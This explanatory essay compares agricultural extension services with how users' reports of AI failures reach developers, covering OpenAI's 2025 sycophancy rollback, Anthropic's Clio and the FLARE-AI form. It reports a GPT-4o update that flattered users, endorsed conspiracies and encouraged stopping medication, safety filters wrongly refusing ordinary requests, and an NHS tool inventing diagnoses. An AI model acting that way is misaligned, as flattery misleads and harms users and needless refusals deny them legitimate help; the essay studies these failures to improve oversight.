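# What agricultural extension services teach about reporting AI failures to developers and regulators

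## What is an agricultural extension service, and why compare it with AI?

An agricultural extension service brings research-based advice to farmers and also takes farmers' problems back to researchers. The name comes from England, where discussions at Oxford and Cambridge about teaching people near their homes led to the first "university extension" lectures in 1867. By the 1890s, the lectures included farming. The United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) treats extension as a form of education, mostly for adults and outside school.

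People who use AI at work are in something like a farmer's position. Someone far away designs the product, the conditions of use differ from place to place, and the user is often the first to see it fail. *Agricultural Extension* (Anderson and Feder, 2004) points out that farmers' needs vary even within a small area, with soil, elevation and microclimate. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a common reporting form, argues that the organisations that build and run general-purpose AI cannot find every critical flaw themselves, especially when people use a system in settings its builders never considered. Extension services have been trying to get observations back from the field for more than a century. Their record is often poor, but it is worth examining because researchers have studied it closely.

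### Agents, specialists and research stations

Farmers meet the extension agent, a field worker who visits farms and answers questions. The agent relies on a subject-matter specialist, an expert in one crop or one kind of problem, such as corn or insect pests. The specialist relies on researchers, many of them at experiment stations, where they breed varieties and run field trials. Advice on which variety to sow, how much fertiliser to apply and when to spray travels down this chain to the farmer. Upward feedback is information that travels from users in the field to those who design the product or the advice. If a new variety fell over in the wind, or the recommended spray costs more than the crop it saves, that information should travel back up the chain.

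Whether farmers' feedback reaches researchers depends a good deal on who talks to whom. Swanson's *Strengthening research-extension-farmer linkages* describes two versions of the chain between them. In the badly linked version, researchers choose the problem, run the trials and send a report to the extension service. A specialist then has to turn the report into advice, usually without the training to work out whether following it would be profitable. The advice may maximise output, as the government wants, when the farmer wants to maximise income. Farmers have no say at any point. In the well-linked version, researchers, specialists and farmers first assess together what the farmers have, what holds them back and what they want most, then keep working together until they have tested the new practice on farmers' own fields. Both versions are diagrams of how a system could run, so they show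 where feedback can enter but not how much it helps.

### From Dublin in 1847 to 600,000 staff

Jones and Garforth's *The history, development, and future of agricultural extension* dates the first modern service to the Irish potato famine. In 1847 the new British viceroy, the Earl of Clarendon, pressed the Royal Agricultural Improvement Society of Ireland to send travelling instructors into the most distressed districts to show small farmers how to cultivate better and grow root crops other than potatoes. The instructors reported every week to the society in Dublin, so modern extension has included field reports from the start, though these went to a head office. German states began appointing itinerant teachers in the mid-1850s, and in 1879 France set up the first national service funded entirely by the state.

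The United States set up agricultural research before extension. The Hatch Act of 1887 established experiment stations at the land-grant colleges, the state colleges that Congress had supported with grants of land since 1862. The Smith-Lever Act of 1914 then created the Cooperative Extension Service, run jointly by federal, state and county governments, with the state college as the extension agency. Jones and Garforth quote its purpose as set by Congress, which was "diffusing among the people of the United States useful and practical information" and encouraging them to apply it. The clause covers sending information to the public but not bringing information back, so any feedback from the public depended on how people ran the service.

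According to Rivera and Cary, in *Privatizing agricultural extension*, most other countries have started their extension services only since the 1950s and 1960s, and the older services of rich countries also got much more money after the Second World War, when a backlog of new science had built up. Former colonies commonly rebuilt extension under their own ministries of agriculture. By about 1990 the world had about 600,000 extension workers, 95 per cent of them in public systems. Anderson and Feder put the number at nearly a million in 2004, with more than nine in ten of them in developing countries.

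The American service is a small part of that total. Rivera and Cary report that in 1993 it had about 9,000 agents, 4,000 specialists and 1,000 directors and support staff. Specialists therefore made up nearly three in ten of its staff. Swanson's target for a working system is two in ten, and most systems have too few competent specialists.

The American service is distinctive because it is part of the universities that do the research. NIFA, the federal agency that oversees it, counts more than 100 land-grant institutions, which lead the work in their states while agents carry it out locally. A specialist there can see a farmer's problem on the university's own plots. In most developing countries, Anderson and Feder write, research and extension are separate organisations that often compete for the same money. Researchers have higher status and earn their recognition from other scientists,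 so they give little weight to an extension manager's view of what they should study. A farmer's observation has to pass from the extension organisation to the research organisation before any researcher takes it up.

### One crop problem, seven steps

Seven things have to happen for a farmer's observation to lead to a remedy. The farmer notices something wrong, decides it isn't their own mistake, and reports it. Someone diagnoses the problem, pools it with other cases, and gets the result to a person with the authority to act. Finally, the farmer hears back.

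A corn problem in the American Midwest in the summer of 2025 went through most of these. On some plants the topmost leaves stayed wrapped around the tassel, the male flower at the top of the stalk. The pollen came late, the silks on the ears had come out on time or early, and part of the ear set no kernels. (The grower in what follows is a composite: the specialists and reporters who wrote about that summer described many fields, and no single farm from start to finish.)

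The problem was hard to notice because the crop looked excellent from the road. Mark Licht, a cropping systems specialist at Iowa State University, says in AgWeb's *What's Really Causing the Tight Tassel Wrap Pollination Problems This Year?* that the tassels stayed wrapped for three to five days, then opened as usual. A grower who missed those days would discover the problem only by walking into the field and peeling back husks.

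The problem might have been the grower's own fault, since growers choose the planting date and the seed. Purdue Extension's *Wrapped Tassels In Corn* (2025) helped farmers in Indiana judge this. It described several side-by-side comparisons in which one hybrid had badly wrapped tassels while its neighbour, planted on the same day, did not. A farmer with two hybrids in one field therefore already had a rough experiment, and the result suggested that the cause was the seed, or at least that seed in that year's weather, rather than the farming.

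Purdue Extension asked growers to note the hybrid, planting date and field conditions, and to tell their local Extension office or the specialist directly. In Iowa, farmers were still having Licht and other agronomists visit their fields after the wrapping had stopped. The specialists tentatively attributed the wrapping to a growth spurt just before flowering, which heat and plentiful moisture had set off in hybrids prone to it. Observers differed on details such as planting date. Licht saw the trouble mostly in corn planted in April, while Purdue's cases ran from late April to the middle of May. An agronomist with the seed brand Dekalb, in AgWeb's *Insights From Seed Companies on Tackling Tassel Wrap Challenges* (2025), had seen it in corn planted in both months and did not think planting date mattered.

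The way to settle a disagreement like that one is to pool reports from many farmers. In *Are you seeing wrapped tassels shedding pollen?*, Licht asked farmers to fill in a questionnaire with their county, hybrid and planting date. Reports eventually came from ten states and involved multiple seed brands. They showed that the problem occurred in particular hybrids, regardless of which company sold them, which no farmer could have learned from one field.

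Extension specialists, however, depend on seed companies to change a hybrid. Farm Journal, which publishes AgWeb, approached all the major seed companies that supply the region, and some did not respond. Two said that their agronomists were not seeing the problem in their products. Corteva issued a statement about the unusual weather. The manager of Channel's corn range gave a fairly weak assurance that its breeders knew of the issue and were probably going over it "with a finer tooth comb", but added that Channel's own corn had pollinated well.

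Growers who report a problem can wait years for a full answer. In July 2016, people reported deformed ears of corn in fields from the Texas Panhandle to Illinois. CropWatch's *Corn Ear Formation Issues*, a notice from Nebraska's extension service, gathered early reports by county and told farmers what to look for when checking ears before harvest. Growers also got the specialists' best guess that summer, but not a settled cause or a list of hybrids to avoid. Ortez, McMechan and colleagues (2022), in *Abnormal ear development in corn*, then sampled affected and healthy plants from 15 farmers' fields. The team had suspected a mixture of weather stress, genetics and management. Confirming this took five years of work with growers and seed companies, according to DWFI's *Understanding Corn Ear Abnormalities to Close Yield Gaps*, from the University of Nebraska's water and food institute.

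### A nurse and a sepsis alert

In AI, a developer is the organisation that builds a model or system, and a deployer is the organisation that puts it to use, such as a hospital or school. A frontline user is someone who works with the deployed system, such as a nurse, clerk or teacher. Longpre and colleagues distinguish flaws from incidents. A flaw is a condition or behaviour of the system that allows an undesirable effect or a policy breach, whether or not anyone has yet suffered from it. An incident is a real event that led to harm, loss or a policy breach. By analogy, a hybrid prone to wrapped tassels has a flaw, and the loss of a quarter of a field's kernels is an incident.

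Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*, published in February 2026, describes a case from a few years earlier involving Adam Hart, a nurse at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada. An elderly woman had arrived in the emergency department with dangerously low blood pressure, and the hospital's AI system flagged her for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The hospital's protocol called for giving her intravenous fluids quickly. Hart examined her and saw a dialysis catheter below her collarbone. Her kidneys weren't keeping up, and he warned that the fluid could end up in her lungs.

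Noticing the problem was easy for Hart, a nurse with the patient in front of him, but the second step was harder. The charge nurse told him to give the fluids anyway because of the alert, and his refusal looked like defiance. A farmer with a bad field may wonder privately who is to blame, whereas Hart had a colleague telling him on the spot that he was in the wrong. A doctor who overheard the argument stepped in and ordered dopamine, a drug that would raise the woman's blood pressure without adding fluid.

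The article mentions no report from Hart to the hospital's management or to the developer, and no investigation of the alert. It isn't clear that the software was wrong. The woman may well have had sepsis, in which case the fault lay in a protocol that tied the alert to a standard dose of fluids regardless of the state of her kidneys. Someone would have had to investigate to know whether the developer needed to fix a false alarm or the hospital needed to change a rigid protocol.

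The case did reach a public collection of AI failures, the AI Incident Database, as *Incident 1374* (2026). An editor created the entry four days after the magazine's article appeared, using only that article. Measured against Licht's three questions to farmers, the entry lacks detail. It gives the place but not the product, because the editor could list the developer only as unknown, and it uses the magazine's date because the editor had no other. Nobody can match such an entry with one from another hospital that runs the same software, or send it to the company that made the software. The case also may not belong in the database. Nobody was physically harmed, so under Longpre and colleagues' definitions it looks more like a flaw than an incident, and it would not have qualified for a collection that required harm.

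Even when everyone agrees that an AI output was false, the question of fault can stop a report from going further. *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses* (Nolan, 2025) describes a healthy man in London who was invited to a diabetic eye screening. At a routine blood test the next day, a nurse questioned the diagnosis and went through his notes with him. Annie, an AI tool made by Anima Health, had produced a summary that listed type 2 diabetes and probable heart disease, though he had been to hospital with tonsillitis. The summary also placed the hospital in a "Health City" that does not exist. A National Health Service representative called the episode a one-off human error, in which a member of staff spotted the mistake, got distracted and saved the wrong version. That may explain how the false summary got into his file, but it doesn't explain why the tool produced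 it. Anima Health did not answer Nolan's questions.

Nurses' doubts sometimes lead the deployer to act. At UC Davis Health in California, nurses complained that a chest sensor called BioButton sent alerts too vague to use. The hospital had been running the sensor alongside its existing monitors, so it could compare them much as the farmer could compare two hybrids in one field. After about a year it decided against adopting the device, because the alerts offered no clear advantage. This solved the problem at UC Davis, but the manufacturer and other hospitals would learn from it only if someone told them.

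What worked for corn may not work for software, which changes faster than seed and often has a deployer between user and developer. The comparison supplies hypotheses, each of which needs to be tested separately against evidence from AI in use. One hypothesis is that visiting specialists pass on observations that would otherwise go unreported. A farmer in Iowa could call out such a specialist, but Hart's story has no equivalent. A second hypothesis is that most observations are lost before anyone files a report, while the user is still working out whose fault the failure was. If so, easier reporting forms will recover only a small part of what users see.

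## How do users' observations of AI failures reach developers today?

Chatbot users can report a bad answer without leaving the page. ChatGPT, for example, has thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each reply. According to OpenAI's help pages, a user with a serious complaint taps thumbs down, then "Select an issue", then "Safety or Legal concern", and follows the prompts. Farmers never had such a short route for reporting a problem. But most users presumably stop at the first tap, and a thumbs-down alone gives developers very little information, since the answer may have been false, rude or just too long. Users also have to notice the failure. A clerk who believes a false answer has no reason to press thumbs down, and may well press thumbs up.

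A support ticket lets the user explain the problem. But support staff's job is to get that customer working again, and once they find a workaround they can close the ticket without asking why the model failed. At work, the ticket often goes to the deployer's own IT desk, or to the firm that sold the product, which may be running another company's model. Even a report that reaches the developer can go to the wrong team. When Longpre and colleagues consulted AI companies about FLARE-AI, their common reporting form, the companies wanted clear routes to their separate teams for security, privacy, user support, safeguards and safety.

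Developers also have forms for particular kinds of complaint. OpenAI's Report Content form is for output that breaks its rules or falls short of what users expect. *Transparency & content moderation*, which OpenAI updated in May 2026, commits the company to responding to user reports about content violations and describes its automated detection. A false diagnosis is not obviously a content violation, so the commitment may not cover what a nurse would want to report. According to OpenAI's help pages, if users report a website that ChatGPT relied on, the company's Model Quality team may filter out unreliable sources in future answers.

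The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* found that responses were rare, though its sample was small. OpenAI's staff may have read and used reports that they never answered, but the people who sent those reports can't tell whether anyone read or used them.

### The sycophancy rollback of April 2025

In one well-documented case, users' complaints helped get a model withdrawn within days, although their ratings had favoured it. OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive decisions.

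OpenAI published two accounts. The earlier one, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) explains how that feedback could have caused it. In one stage of training, the model writes responses, OpenAI scores them using several reward signals, and the training makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely. The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so the new signal favoured agreement. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. If that is right, users' ratings helped to cause the sycophancy as well as failing to reveal it.

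Before launch, OpenAI's offline evaluations, which are tests on fixed sets of questions, generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing its ratings and usage with those of the old one. Those users seemed to like it. But some of OpenAI's expert testers, who spend long sessions talking to each new model, worried about the change in tone and style, and some felt that its behaviour was "slightly off". None of them explicitly named sycophancy, and no launch test measured it, although OpenAI had been discussing the risk for a while. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable results from many users than to the vague unease of a few experienced testers, and later called that the wrong decision.

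An A/B test like this has the same weakness as judging corn from the road. It measured whether people liked the answers at the time, and a flattering answer scores well regardless of what it leads the person to do next.

OpenAI spent the two days after the launch watching early usage. By Sunday it could see that the model was misbehaving, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days. OpenAI could act before it had a full diagnosis because it still had the old model and could switch everyone back to it, whereas a farmer who has planted a bad hybrid cannot switch to another one in July.

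In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) think public complaints were essential. People were posting that ChatGPT had encouraged users to stop taking their medication and had endorsed conspiracy theories, and enough of them posted about the same problem for OpenAI to notice. OpenAI's own accounts are vaguer. The first thanks everyone who spoke up, and the second refers to "internal signals, including user feedback". The complaints very probably contributed, but OpenAI has not said which signal persuaded it, so the case is weaker evidence for the power of social media than it may seem.

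OpenAI promised that concerns about a model's behaviour could block a launch even when the A/B tests looked good. It said some users might get to try new versions early and comment on them directly. It also promised to announce even subtle updates, having not announced the April update because it expected it to be minor. Announcements matter for reporting because a user who doesn't know that the model changed is more likely to blame their own wording when the answers get worse.

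### Failures that nobody would share

ChatGPT's sycophancy was very well suited to complaints on social media. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, and the fault seemed to affect all kinds of them, so people who saw a complaint could recognise the problem. Anyone could produce an example in a minute, and the examples were funny or alarming. Dai and colleagues point out that some posts came less from ordinary use than from people inventing absurd prompts to see how far the model would go.

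Many serious failures have none of these advantages. Dai and colleagues argue that a flaw may affect only a small group of users, in ways that nobody could turn into a popular post. Suppose a medical scribe, software that drafts a doctor's notes, tends to make errors with drugs that patients must take on a schedule. Recognizing the errors takes clinical knowledge, and a nurse cannot post the screenshot that would prove them because it contains a patient's record. The software may also have only a few thousand users, spread across hospitals whose staffs never talk to one another. If the developer learns of such a failure at all, it will be by some other route.

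Researchers can learn more from social media by reading it systematically. Dai and colleagues describe a separate analysis, by Dai and co-authors, of posts on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Posts about using it for therapy, companionship or emotional support appeared to grow substantially after GPT-4o came out in May 2024, and an analyst following the forum could have spotted this almost as it happened. The posts could not show how common such use was among people who never post, or whether the new model had caused the growth. They could still give a developer a useful early warning, as long as nobody treats the number of posts as a measure of how many users have the problem.

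### Incident databases and bug bounties

Public incident databases accept reports about any company's system, unlike developers' own forms. They rely largely on the press. The AI Incident Database collects incidents reported in the news, and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that gathers AI headlines from around the world. These databases can therefore include a failure that a developer would prefer to keep quiet, if a journalist has reported it.

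Dai and colleagues object that an entry in an incident database often reveals little about how a particular system behaves. When they wrote, the newest entry in the AI Incident Database was about New Orleans police using facial recognition software despite a ban. The harm came from the decision to use the software rather than from a specific failure of it. People can count such entries by type and severity, but the counts are of little use to a developer. The entry for the sepsis alert in Nevada has the same limitation.

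In a bug bounty, a company pays outsiders to find and demonstrate flaws, so the reports tend to be specific, and they go straight to people who can fix the problem. But bounties accept a narrow range of reports. Longpre and colleagues found that many AI bounties concentrate on traditional security and exclude bias, fairness and misinformation. Google defines four kinds of prompt attack, in which someone manipulates a model through its input, and its AI bounty accepts three of them. Anthropic's bounty for model safety was open only by invitation. If a teacher notices that a marking tool is harsh on pupils writing in a second language, a bounty probably wouldn't pay for the report, even though the problem is important.

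### Searching the logs

All of these routes depend on someone outside the company deciding to report a problem. Developers can also search their own records of conversations for problems that nobody reported. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic does this for its Claude models.

A language model first summarises one aspect of each conversation, such as what the user asked for, and leaves out private details. Software converts each summary into a list of numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers, and k-means, a standard algorithm, groups the summaries into clusters. A model then writes a title and description for each cluster. Clio discards clusters that come from too few accounts or conversations, or whose descriptions still contain private information. Analysts browse the remaining clusters without reading the conversations. Tamkin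 and colleagues tested the method on 19,476 artificial conversations whose subjects they already knew, and Clio recovered the right categories with 94 per cent accuracy, compared with 5 per cent for guessing. They estimated that analysing 100,000 conversations costs $48.81.

The method can find problems that no single user could report. Clio found a network of automated accounts that were all asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic, although none of the conversations broke a rule on its own. It also showed that Anthropic's safety filters had been wrongly flagging the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters and requests for help with CVs as harmful, which the people in those conversations may never have known.

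Rare failures are much harder to find this way, as Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how private information can leak out of Clio's summaries, gives fewer than 50 conversations as an example of a cluster too small to keep. If a failure occurs once in 100,000 conversations, a sample of a million would contain about ten cases, which is below that minimum even if all ten fell into the same cluster. Analysing five million would raise the expected number to 50 and, at Anthropic's estimate, cost only about $2,400, so money is not the main obstacle. But if the clusters follow what users asked for, the same kind of error in questions about heart drugs and tax will end up in different clusters, unless an analyst already suspects the error and searches for it. Anthropic drops the minimum size when it looks for people misusing Claude, and restricts those results to a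 few authorised staff. It could presumably do the same for the model's own errors, with some loss of privacy.

A more basic limitation is that the log contains only the conversation. In the London case, the nurse found the false diabetes diagnosis by going through the notes with the patient. A record of the AI tool's output would have shown a fluent medical summary that looked much like a correct one. Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio cannot follow what happens after the conversation or prove that a pattern is absent.

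The published analysis is also least useful for workplaces, because it covers individuals on Claude's free and Pro plans and leaves out business customers. For safety investigations, Anthropic also searches some of the traffic from firms that connect their software to Claude, but not the accounts of certain organisations that have agreements against keeping their data. A hospital that negotiates strong privacy terms for its patients may therefore prevent Anthropic from learning about a failure there unless a nurse reports it.

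### One form for many recipients

Work on better forms began with researchers who test AI systems from outside. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* traces FLARE-AI to a 2024 workshop, where participants called for standard flaw reports, disclosure programmes at AI companies and better ways of sharing findings. Longpre then led a 2025 paper that summarised the law and policy, classified existing disclosure methods and offered a sample reporting procedure. Its model was coordinated disclosure in software security, in which whoever finds a flaw tells the affected companies and agrees with them when to tell the public. Dai and colleagues consider this an important start but not enough, because disclosure usually means handling one flaw at a time, not looking for patterns across many reports.

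In the FLARE-AI study, published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Longpre and colleagues first compared what 12 existing reporting systems accept, which questions they contain and what happens to a report afterwards. Between June and August 2025 they also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations on early versions of a new form, which security researchers used to report real flaws they had already found. The experts included 14 academics, the largest group, and nine people from AI developers. None came from hospitals or other deployers, and none were frontline users, so the findings mostly describe the difficulties of people who look for flaws on purpose.

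The 12 systems differ a great deal, as six of them show:

| Reporting system | Total fields | Anonymous reports? | Coordinates with other organisations? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, security bounty | 7 | No | Yes |
| OpenAI, Report Content | 12–15 | No | No |
| Anthropic, security flaws | 9–20 | Yes | Yes |
| AI Incident Database | 19 | Yes | No |
| CERT Coordination Center | 23–29 | Yes | Yes |
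| MITRE ATLAS | 53 | No | Yes |

The CERT Coordination Center, at Carnegie Mellon, helps companies handle software vulnerabilities that affect several of them, and MITRE ATLAS collects attacks on AI systems. Of the 12 reporting systems compared, only three allow anonymous reports, eight coordinate with other organisations, and nine offer a way to make a report public. Report Content is the only one with none of these features. It is also the only developer's form in the comparison meant for general users; the developers' other forms are for security researchers.

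Longpre and colleagues identified five design problems. The forms are hard to find, and many AI researchers did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had them. It is often unclear what a form covers, and organisations classify harms in incompatible ways. Many forms don't collect details that a developer needs to reproduce the fault. Most have a field for the model's name, but Claude, for instance, comes in several versions and modes and runs inside other companies' products. Recipients seldom pass reports on, so someone who finds a fault affecting five developers may have to fill in five forms. Few reporting systems give guidance on material that is illegal to possess, such as sexual images of children.

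FLARE-AI tries to address all five. A reporter first answers three yes-or-no questions: whether harm has already happened, whether someone with bad intentions could use the flaw, and whether the case involves child sexual abuse material. A yes to the last question ends the normal procedure and directs the reporter to the proper authorities. The other two answers determine which questions come next. Only six fields are required, but a reporter with more to tell can fill in up to 30. This was a compromise between reporters, who wanted a short form, and the developers, who wanted a detailed one.

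The software then turns the answers into a standard machine-readable file and suggests which developers, security agencies and incident databases should get it, based on the model the reporter named. The reporter chooses the recipients and can send the file to all of them at once, or just download it. One possible recipient is the CERT Coordination Center, whose experts review the report and, if they think it warranted, contact the affected developers and the companies that build on their models. These experts are the closest this system has to extension's subject-matter specialists, since they can check whether a flaw one person found in one product also exists in others.

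Nobody has yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports. Longpre and colleagues leave that to future research, along with whether it affects how quickly recipients can sort reports. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) announced the release on 1 July, when the system was a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations. No figures on FLARE-AI's use seem to have appeared by early December 2026.

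Zhu and colleagues estimate that reporting one flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more of filling in forms. Removing that work should help people who already want to report, but it would help much less if a nurse isn't sure she has anything to report.

Easier reporting can also shift the work to the people who receive the reports. This has happened often in software security in 2026, as AI has made bug reports easy to write. GitHub, which hosts much of the world's software code, split its bug bounty into a public and a private scheme after a flood of AI-generated reports, according to Hale (2026), in *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*. Otto (2026), in *Before you file that AI bug report, OpenAI has some advice*, writes that some volunteers who maintain open-source software were so overwhelmed that they stopped accepting such reports.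 These were mostly reports of ordinary software bugs, not AI failures, but a developer who receives thousands of complaints about a chatbot has the same problem of checking them. A form that sends each report to many recipients could make the problem worse. Security researchers whom Longpre and colleagues consulted foresaw a flood of near-duplicates and suggested software that recognises when two reports describe the same thing.

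### Where observations get lost

The weakest of the seven steps from noticing a failure to hearing back is probably the second, in which users decide whether the failure was their own mistake. The reporting routes that developers provide give users almost no help with this decision. Social media helps a little. Dai and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who posted about an algorithm's behaviour found others who confirmed it. A farmer could get similar reassurance by comparing a crop with a neighbour's field or a second hybrid. A clerk using a chatbot alone usually has no such comparison, and trying again may not settle the matter because a model's answers vary between attempts.

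Users' observations are also poorly pooled, except within a single company. Anthropic can search millions of its own conversations, and OpenAI can count its own ratings, but Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors. Two hospitals with the same faulty tool may each think their case is isolated.

The other weak step is getting a response back to the reporter. FLARE-AI is designed to let recipients send status updates, but recipients have to choose to send them, and anonymous reporters who leave no address can't receive them.

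Diagnosis and access to someone with authority look stronger, at least once a developer accepts that it has a problem. OpenAI had both in April 2025 and restored the old model within days. But its testers had the same access before the launch, and OpenAI launched the new model despite their doubts.

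## When have farmers' observations changed the research?

Users' complaints probably helped persuade OpenAI to withdraw a bad model. Farmers have occasionally done something harder by changing what researchers were trying to make. An influential case comes from the Mantaro Valley, one of Peru's main potato-growing areas. In the late 1970s, huge potato stores stood empty on the high road into the valley because farmers didn't use them. The United Nations and other organisations had spent millions of dollars on such buildings in Peru and elsewhere. Engineers knew that the stores kept potatoes well, and economists had worked out that farmers would earn more by storing their crop there until prices rose in Lima.

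Van Willigen (2002), in *An Interview with Robert Rhoades*, recorded how researchers at the International Potato Center in Lima found out why. Rhoades, an anthropologist, joined the center in 1979. His first attempt to pass on farmers' views went badly. The center had asked him to evaluate a large project for raising potato yields, and he interviewed the roughly 120 farmers who had taken part. The farmers knew that the agronomists were running experiments, but the agronomists hadn't told them what the experiments were, for fear that they would copy the treatments and spoil the comparison. Farmers also cared less about yield than the agronomists assumed. Yield mattered in the low fields, where they grew potatoes for the market, but much less in the higher fields, where they grew them for their families and rituals.

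The center stopped Rhoades's report from circulating and removed him from the team. He kept his job because he had two years of support from the Rockefeller Foundation. The center's storage engineers then asked him to work with them. They had got on well with an earlier anthropologist, Robert Werge, and had little status to lose. They also knew that farmers were rejecting the stores, which may have made them more willing to listen.

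### What the potato farmers wanted

Andean farmers kept their potatoes inside the house, safe from thieves and the evil eye, and took out a few at a time. They were unwilling to hand them over to the manager of a distant building. They also disagreed with the researchers about what counted as a loss, because shrivelled potatoes tasted sweeter and half-rotten ones fed the pigs. But farmers did want help with seed potatoes, the tubers they kept for planting. The new varieties they grew for the market developed long sprouts in storage, which somebody had to break off before planting.

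The engineers knew, as the farmers did not, that sprouts grow long because the house is dark and stay short and strong in diffused light, meaning indirect daylight. This light also turns potatoes green and makes them unfit to eat, so it became useful only after farmers had corrected the researchers' original understanding of the problem, which was how to save eating potatoes.

Even then, the first design was wrong. The engineers again built separate structures, this time on an experiment station, and wanted to put plastic on the sides. The method worked, but farmers ignored it. Farmers who saw the center's fine wooden trays said they would cost too much, so a technologist made racks from local timber. The team then set up small demonstrations in farmers' own compounds and explained the principle, and the farmers worked out the rest themselves.

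Farm Radio International's *Diffused Light Storage for Seed Potatoes* reports that 4,000 farmers in 16 countries had adopted this storage method by 1984. It could raise yields by 15 to 30 per cent and save up to five days' work per hectare on removing sprouts. Farmers rarely copied the extension agents' models. They used verandas, attics and corridors, and one cooperative built a store for 100 tonnes.

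The 4,000 farmers in 16 countries average only 250 per country, although Rhoades remembers the idea spreading "like wildfire". It is also hard to count adopters of a principle. Rhoades claimed in 1987 that 2 per cent of the farmers in a survey had adopted the store as taught, while the other 98 per cent had adopted the idea behind it. That standard would count almost anyone who keeps a tray of potatoes near a window. Still, the method has lasted, and the International Potato Center's *Diffused light stores* (2020) was recommending it four decades later.

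### From farmer-back-to-farmer to "farmer first"

Rhoades and Robert Booth, a storage specialist, turned the experience into a general model at a planning conference in the early 1980s, where they had been given about five minutes to speak. The idea got a hearing partly because Vernon Ruttan, an eminent agricultural economist, stood up and explained how it differed from the center's main approach. He then urged them to publish, and "Farmer-back-to-farmer" appeared in 1982. In the model, researchers and farmers first agree on what the problem is. The researchers propose a solution, then test and adapt it, and farmers decide whether it is any good. If farmers don't use it, the researchers assume that they themselves have misunderstood something and start again.

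A training manual from the FAO, *Session guide*, contrasts this with a "feedback" model, in which farmers provide information but remain passive. A thumbs-down button fits the feedback model well, because the user can reject an answer but has no say in what the developer is trying to improve. If the maker of the sepsis software in Nevada had asked nurses how to make its alerts more accurate, it might have repeated the storage engineers' mistake, because the nurses' real difficulty may have been the hospital's rule about fluids.

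Robert Chambers, a writer on rural development, took up the model under the name "farmer first". Rhoades and Booth had wanted a practical way for scientists and farmers to solve problems together. Chambers added a political concern about poor farmers and whose priorities should come first. The movement that followed affected research more than extension. TNAU's *Farmer Participation in Agricultural Extension*, from an Indian agricultural university, notes that extension offered few concrete examples, and that most "participation" there meant attending meetings or helping to diagnose problems. Farmers seldom had any control over the service. Public agencies disliked user-centred methods because they changed the agencies' power relations with farmers.

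### Choosing beans in Rwanda

Rwandan farmers took over part of the bean breeders' job. Sperling and Scheidegger (1995), in *Participatory Selection of Beans in Rwanda*, reported that beans supplied 65 per cent of the protein people ate and 32 per cent of the calories. About 95 per cent of farmers grew them, at altitudes from 1,000 to 2,200 metres. Growing conditions varied so much that a bean that thrived on a research station might do badly on a poor plot somewhere else.

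Breeders can ask farmers to judge new bean varieties in trials on farms, which show how the beans perform in ordinary conditions and which regions and households they suit. *Breeding to meet farmers' needs* (Sperling, 1989) describes a second, more novel technique, in which farmers judge the trials on the research station. This lets farmers choose before breeders have discarded varieties that farmers might have wanted.

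To test the second technique, Sperling, Loevinsohn and Ntabomvura (1993), in *Rethinking the Farmer's Role in Plant Breeding*, invited local bean experts, mostly women, to the station to assess the varieties growing there and pick the ones they wanted for their own plots. The researchers could then compare the experts' choices with the breeders' by how much they yielded on farms and how long farmers kept growing them. CGIAR's *Gender and Nutrition considerations in Demand Led Breeding* dates this phase to 1988–1990 and says that the experts came from a pool of older women. From 1990 to 1993, women experts also chose on behalf of farmers' research groups backed by charities, independent farmers interested in research, and groups drawn from a commune.

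The beans that farmers chose often yielded more on farms than those the breeders chose, and farmers kept growing them for longer. Sperling and colleagues also found that the method compared well with the standard programme on genetic diversity and research costs. The women treated yield at the research station as only one of several clues to how a bean would grow at home, where conditions were harsher.

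This is better evidence than the potato story because the women were compared with the breeders, and because the harvest could prove the women wrong. Their approval on the day was only a prediction, and OpenAI's A/B test in April 2025 measured only this kind of immediate approval.

There are two reasons for caution. First, each woman in the first phase chose for a plot she knew, while breeders had to choose for much of a country, so her advantage may have come partly from local fit rather than better judgement of beans. Local fit is still a good reason to let local people choose. Second, farmers may keep a variety longer because they picked it themselves, which makes retention a weaker measure than yield.

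The developer of a medical scribe could similarly ask experienced nurses to compare several versions before release, then check some months later which version's notes had needed the fewest corrections. The nurses would need to see the versions while the developer was still willing to drop any of them.

### Biggs's four modes of participation

Farmers who "participate" in research can have very different amounts of influence over it. In 1989, Stephen Biggs reviewed how poor farmers took part in the national research systems of nine countries and distinguished four modes of participation. The AI counterparts in the table are not his.

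| Mode | What farmers do | AI counterpart (not from Biggs) |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | Provide land or labour for the researchers' own trial | People rate answers for pay, following the developer's rules |
| Consultative | Describe their problems; researchers then design the solution | A developer interviews nurses, then redesigns an alert without them |
| Collaborative | Work with researchers throughout the project | Nurses and engineers decide together what counts as a bad alert, and test each version on a ward |
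| Collegiate | Run their own experiments, with researchers' support | A hospital's staff run their own tests, and the developer supplies access and technical help |

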